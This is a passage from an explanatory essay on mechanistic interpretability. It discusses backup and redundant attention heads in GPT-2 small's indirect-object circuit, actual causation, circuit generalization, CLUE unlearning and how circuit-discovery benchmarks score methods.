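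Halpern applies this to an example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Suzy's throw is a cause because, if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the intact bottle, the bottle would have survived without her throw. Billy's throw is not a cause, since no facts we could hold fixed in this way would make whether the bottle shatters depend on his throw.

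The same test works on the two small networks used earlier to illustrate redundancy. In both, the input u is 1 and the normal output is 1.

| | Parallel redundancy: min(1, a + b) | Dormant backup: a + b, where b = u × (1 − a) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal values | a = 1, b = 1 | a = 1, b = 0 |
| Output without a, if b can respond | 1 | 1 |
| Output without a, if b stays at its normal value | 1 | 0 |
| Status of a | part of a joint cause | a cause |
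| Status of b | part of a joint cause | not a cause |

Interpretability researchers already use a test close to Halpern's. Path patching also freezes the other heads, which is how Wang and colleagues found the name movers despite their backups. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) uses a related test of whether the outcome would depend on the candidate cause if one ignored the backup process.

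Philosophers agree less about overdetermination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Lewis, who developed the best-known counterfactual theory of causation, thought people have no clear judgement about such cases. The match and the lightning are two separate causes under Halpern's earlier definitions and parts of one cause under his 2015 definition. The two have the same status under all of these definitions, so none supports keeping one half of a redundant pair and dropping the other.

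The answer can also depend on how precisely we describe the outcome. Halpern shows that the lightning becomes a cause in its own right if the description includes how the fire started, not only that it did. Similarly, ablating one of two heads may lower the score of "Mary" but leave it as the model's first choice. In that case, the head makes a difference only if the description of the outcome includes the score.

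Freezing can give a component too much credit. Halpern discusses a bodyguard who puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin who adds poison only because the antidote is there. If we freeze the presence of the poison, removing the antidote kills the victim, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival, even though there would have been no poison without it. Similarly, if a later neuron always cancels a head's contribution, freezing the neuron makes the head look important even though the two together never affect the output. Halpern would handle such cases by also considering which situations are normal.

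### Why single ablations miss causes

Mueller argues that researchers have taken the but-for test for granted and that it biases their findings in predictable ways. In one example, two neurons feed a third whose response levels off, as in the capped sum min(1, a + b). Ablating either one alone has little effect, so a search may leave out both.

Mueller thinks dormant backups should be easier to find than overdetermined mechanisms, because researchers can ablate the components they already know about and see which others start to matter. With overdetermination, there may be no known component to start from. Mueller also expects a single ablation to find the primary component in a case of preemption, but this works only if the backups compensate weakly, and they compensated almost completely for the loss of GPT-2 small's name movers.

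How common overdetermination is in language models remains uncertain. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that when components have similar effects, those effects usually add up, so each component can be detected. *Representation in large language models* (2025) calls overdetermination ubiquitous in neural networks but does not regard it as an obstacle in principle to interpretability. The OR gates that Chen, Yang and colleagues later reported in GPT-2 small come close to demonstrating simultaneous overdetermination, because one input had almost as much effect as two.

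Mueller warns against accepting the loss of a few components to keep a search manageable, because the losses may not be random. If models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, searches will keep missing the more redundant kinds, and researchers will get a distorted picture of what models represent.

Single ablations also miss some components even when there are no backups, because dependence does not always carry along a chain of causes. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The survival depended on the ducking, and the ducking depended on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a component can shape an important intermediate step without much affecting the final answer.

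Mueller found an example in Pythia-70M, a small language model that can continue a numbered list. An existing circuit included a layer-3 feature that promoted the next item in a sequence, but nothing that fed into that feature. Mueller then searched for features that affected its activity, rather than the model's final answer, and found earlier features that detected single numbers, later ones that detected lists of numbers, and even later ones that detected increasing lists. Including every such local influence would make the circuit unreadable, so Mueller recommends keeping those that most shorten the description of what the model does.

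### Explaining only what the undamaged model did

Halpern's test supports leaving a fully dormant backup out of an explanation. If we want to explain why GPT-2 small wrote "Mary" after a particular sentence, a head that contributed nothing to that output is not part of the reason.

The argument for leaving out idle parts doesn't justify choosing the smallest faithful circuit. Such a circuit also omits parts that were active in parallel, and it may even keep a backup in place of the primary component. Explaining only what happened requires measuring what each part did in the normal run, which can't be inferred from a circuit's small size.

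A much smaller transformer illustrates the difference between a mechanism that would be enough for a task and the one a model uses. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained models with no MLP layers on a symbolic version of the indirect-object task. Each sequence had two names, a repeat of one, a marker, and then the other name as the answer. Six names and two possible orders gave only 60 sequences.

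A model with one attention head learned that the answer was one of the two names but couldn't tell which. With two heads in a single layer, it was always right. One head mostly added the vectors of both names, and the other mostly added the right name's vector and subtracted the wrong one's:

(right + wrong) + (right − wrong) = 2 × right

The wrong name cancels out in this sum. The real heads match the sum only approximately, but nothing in it resembles GPT-2 small's mechanism, which uses duplicate-token, S-inhibition and name-mover heads.

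Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each, which solved the task differently: the second head used the first one's output. The 2025 version attributes this mainly to the second head's queries and values, while the published version (Adhikari, 2026) emphasises queries and keys. Two heads are therefore enough for the symbolic task, but it doesn't follow that GPT-2 small uses a two-head mechanism with 24 spares. Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models may be more complicated because those models learn many tasks at once. The symbolic task is also far easier, with one sentence pattern and six names.

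Another argument for leaving out idle parts is that ablation may create the behaviour it seems to reveal. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that an intervention can push a network into internal states that no ordinary input produces, and that these states can activate pathways the network never otherwise uses. The effects may go unnoticed in the contexts a researcher tests but change the output in others. An apparent backup mechanism found this way might therefore be an artifact of the ablation.

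*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) measured how often interventions on a model work through pathways that are idle in normal use. The researchers planted pathways that stayed inactive on every test prompt, then searched for interventions that would produce a chosen answer. On a task about gender, 81 to 100 per cent of the successful interventions found by one optimisation method worked mainly through the planted pathways. But in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on individual units operating outside their normal range.

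The danger is therefore real but seems rare in models that nobody has tampered with. The evidence about backups is indirect, because these interventions were meant to change the model's answer, whereas an ablation reveals a backup when the answer stays the same. Some backup name movers also copy names in ordinary text, so at least those heads are not products of the ablation.

### Predicting what happens on new inputs

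An explanation that fails on slightly different inputs has a more practical defect than one that fails when attention heads are removed, because every user gives a language model new sentences and few will ever remove a head.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the 26-head circuit on sentences on which it should fail. One version of the usual sentence adds "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, so both names occur twice and discarding the repeated names leaves no answer. A longer version also adds "Mary sat on a bench", so "Mary" occurs three times. The table gives logit differences.

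| | Full model | 26-head circuit | Same heads with more connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once (original task) | 3.48 | 3.12 | |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The model performed worse on the new sentences, but the circuit's performance hardly dropped. As a percentage of the model's score, the circuit's score therefore rose from 90 to 129 and then to 259.

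The way the researchers tested the circuit caused this result. In the original task only "John" occurs twice, so the circuit includes connections that carry information from the second "John" to the duplicate-token heads. The test replaces everything outside the circuit with averages. In the new sentences, the second "Mary" should send a competing signal along similar connections, but ablating them removes that signal and leaves "John" as the only name to suppress. S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the two repeated names in the full model, but strongly favours "John" in the circuit. Nainani and colleagues call this effect "S2 Hacking", after the second mention of the subject.

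Restoring 10 connections from the second "Mary" brought the circuit to 77 per cent of the model's score. For the longer sentences, restoring 20 connections brought it to 79 per cent. The original circuit had 110 connections, and the restored ones required no extra heads.

This supports including some parts that are idle on the original sentences, but those parts are connections that had no information to carry, not backups for failed components. Nainani and colleagues found that the usual name movers still copied the name and that no other head had a large enough direct effect to count as a new name mover. There is therefore no sign that the backup name movers take over when the input is changed in these ways.

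Later studies have tested the task on a wider range of sentences. Rai and colleagues found that circuits for some variants fail on others, and *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces circuits over 15 wordings with the names in both orders. Nainani and colleagues found that GPT-2 small does better on the doubled-name sentences when "Mary" comes first. They trace this to head 2.2, which mostly attends to whichever name appears first.

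A circuit should arguably predict a model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examines this with 60,000 indirect-object sentences, on which the model chose the wrong name 640 times. A circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model on 98.9 per cent of the sentences but explain none of its errors. The study looks for additional head outputs that make the circuit reproduce those errors. Reproducing errors is therefore a reason to add parts that an average score would not reveal.

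Researchers who want an explanation to be predictive have to say which inputs and which removals it should cover, because a circuit that predicted the result of every possible removal might have to include most of the model. Even with its backups, the 26-head circuit failed badly on the most damaging removals that Wang and colleagues found.

### Reporting which part takes over

Halpern's account of the broken bottle suggests a way to include a backup without calling it a cause. In the causal model, Billy is the backup, and his rock hits the bottle if he throws and Suzy's rock has not already hit. We need this rule to hold Billy's miss fixed and show that Suzy's throw, not Billy's, was the cause.

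An explanation of a circuit could likewise list the heads that produce the answer in a normal run, then add a rule such as "if the name movers are missing, head 10.2 copies the name". In the small network with a dormant backup, the equation b = u × (1 − a) is such a rule.

The alternative is to report a family of complete circuits, but each OR gate multiplies the number of equally small circuits, so the list quickly becomes unwieldy. A single diagram with the OR gates marked "either input is enough" contains the same information. A bare list also doesn't show which circuit the model normally uses, which is a problem with the low-overlap circuits that Chen, Jin and colleagues found.

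Marking the gates is useful when someone wants to remove a behaviour. *CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to unlearning, which means making a model lose certain knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, while keeping its other abilities. The method finds one circuit for the behaviour to remove and another for an ability to keep, labels the AND and OR gates in both, and turns the gates into logical conditions. A program then searches for an assignment that switches off the unwanted behaviour and preserves the wanted ability.

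Suppose that the unwanted behaviour needs A or B, and the ability to keep needs both B and C.

- To stop the behaviour, A and B must both change, because either one is enough to produce it.
- To keep the ability, B and C must both stay as they are.

A can change freely and C must stay as it is, but B is in conflict because it supports both the unwanted behaviour and the ability to be preserved. CLUE therefore trains neurons like B to forget the behaviour while preserving the ability, and trains neurons like A only to forget. If a search for the smallest circuit behind the unwanted behaviour had returned only A, it would not have identified B as a neuron to change, and the behaviour could have survived through B.

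In one test, the researchers tried to remove knowledge about cyberattacks from a seven-billion-parameter model while keeping its ability to classify sentiment. The best earlier method in the comparison was WAGLE, which also selects the weights to change.

| | Original model | WAGLE | CLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on cyberattack questions (lower is better) | 55.5% | 29.2% | 26.7% |
| Accuracy on sentiment | 72.7% | 77.1% | 91.0% |
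| Average accuracy on unrelated tasks | 62.4% | 38.4% | 38.8% |
| Share of parameters changed | | 90% | 58% |

CLUE produced the most forgetting in 10 of 12 combinations of knowledge to remove and ability to keep, but accuracy on unrelated tasks still fell by more than a third in this test. The gates also did not separate the neurons cleanly, with about 4 per cent free to forget and 44 per cent in conflict.

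These results do not show how much knowing the gates helps. When Chen and colleagues trained all neurons in the second stage instead of only the conflicting ones, accuracy on sentiment fell by 26 percentage points. That supports sorting neurons into groups, but a method without AND or OR labels might sort them just as well. The results lack a comparison with the same procedure run on shuffled labels, or on circuits without the redundant edges. Denser circuits led to more forgetting, as expected if sparse ones omit alternative routes, but they also matched the model more closely in general, which could explain the difference.

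Their earlier experiment on harmful responses is more direct evidence that leaving out redundant edges has a drawback, since removing circuits that included more of these edges suppressed the responses further.

### What benchmarks reward

Researchers who develop search methods have little incentive to find backups if the standard tests ignore them. The benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, led by the same Mueller who wrote about missed causes, asks each method for circuits of several sizes, from 0.1 per cent of a model's edges upwards. If f(k) is the faithfulness ratio of the circuit that keeps a share k of the edges, the two scores are

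CPR = ∫ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, with k running from 0 to 1

Mueller and colleagues designed two metrics that reward faithfulness and small size together. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when circuits do the task well, and the circuit-model distance (CMD) is lower when they match the full model. The researchers recommend CMD for explaining the full algorithm behind a behaviour, because it also gives credit for finding components that work against the right answer.

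Neither score rewards a circuit for including backups. The test never removes a primary component from the circuit, so a backup is never needed, and including it uses up edges. The penalty is small but can affect the ranking. If one method matches the model with 1 per cent of the edges and another needs 2 per cent because it includes backups, their CMD scores differ by roughly 0.01. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the leading methods score 0.02 or 0.03.

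CPR can also reward a circuit for differing from the model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. The best new entry scored 2.43 on this task, so its circuits, averaged over sizes, favoured the right name more than twice as strongly as the full model did.

Arad and colleagues describe the aim as finding "a minimal set of model components necessary" for a behaviour, although neither component in a redundant pair is necessary on its own. Another successful entry discarded edges that helped on some samples of the data and hurt on others. They suggest this may suppress components with strong but inconsistent effects. Those components could include a backup that matters only on some sentences.

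The benchmark also includes a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to solve the indirect-object task with a known circuit, so they could check whether each method finds the right edges. Patching each edge individually scored 0.28, where 1 is perfect, while giving edges random scores got 0.44. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the patching method may have had too few examples, and that testing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing several together. In a 2024 paper, Mueller recommends building small models with overdetermination and preemption planted in them. A benchmark that included such models could give methods credit for finding backup parts.
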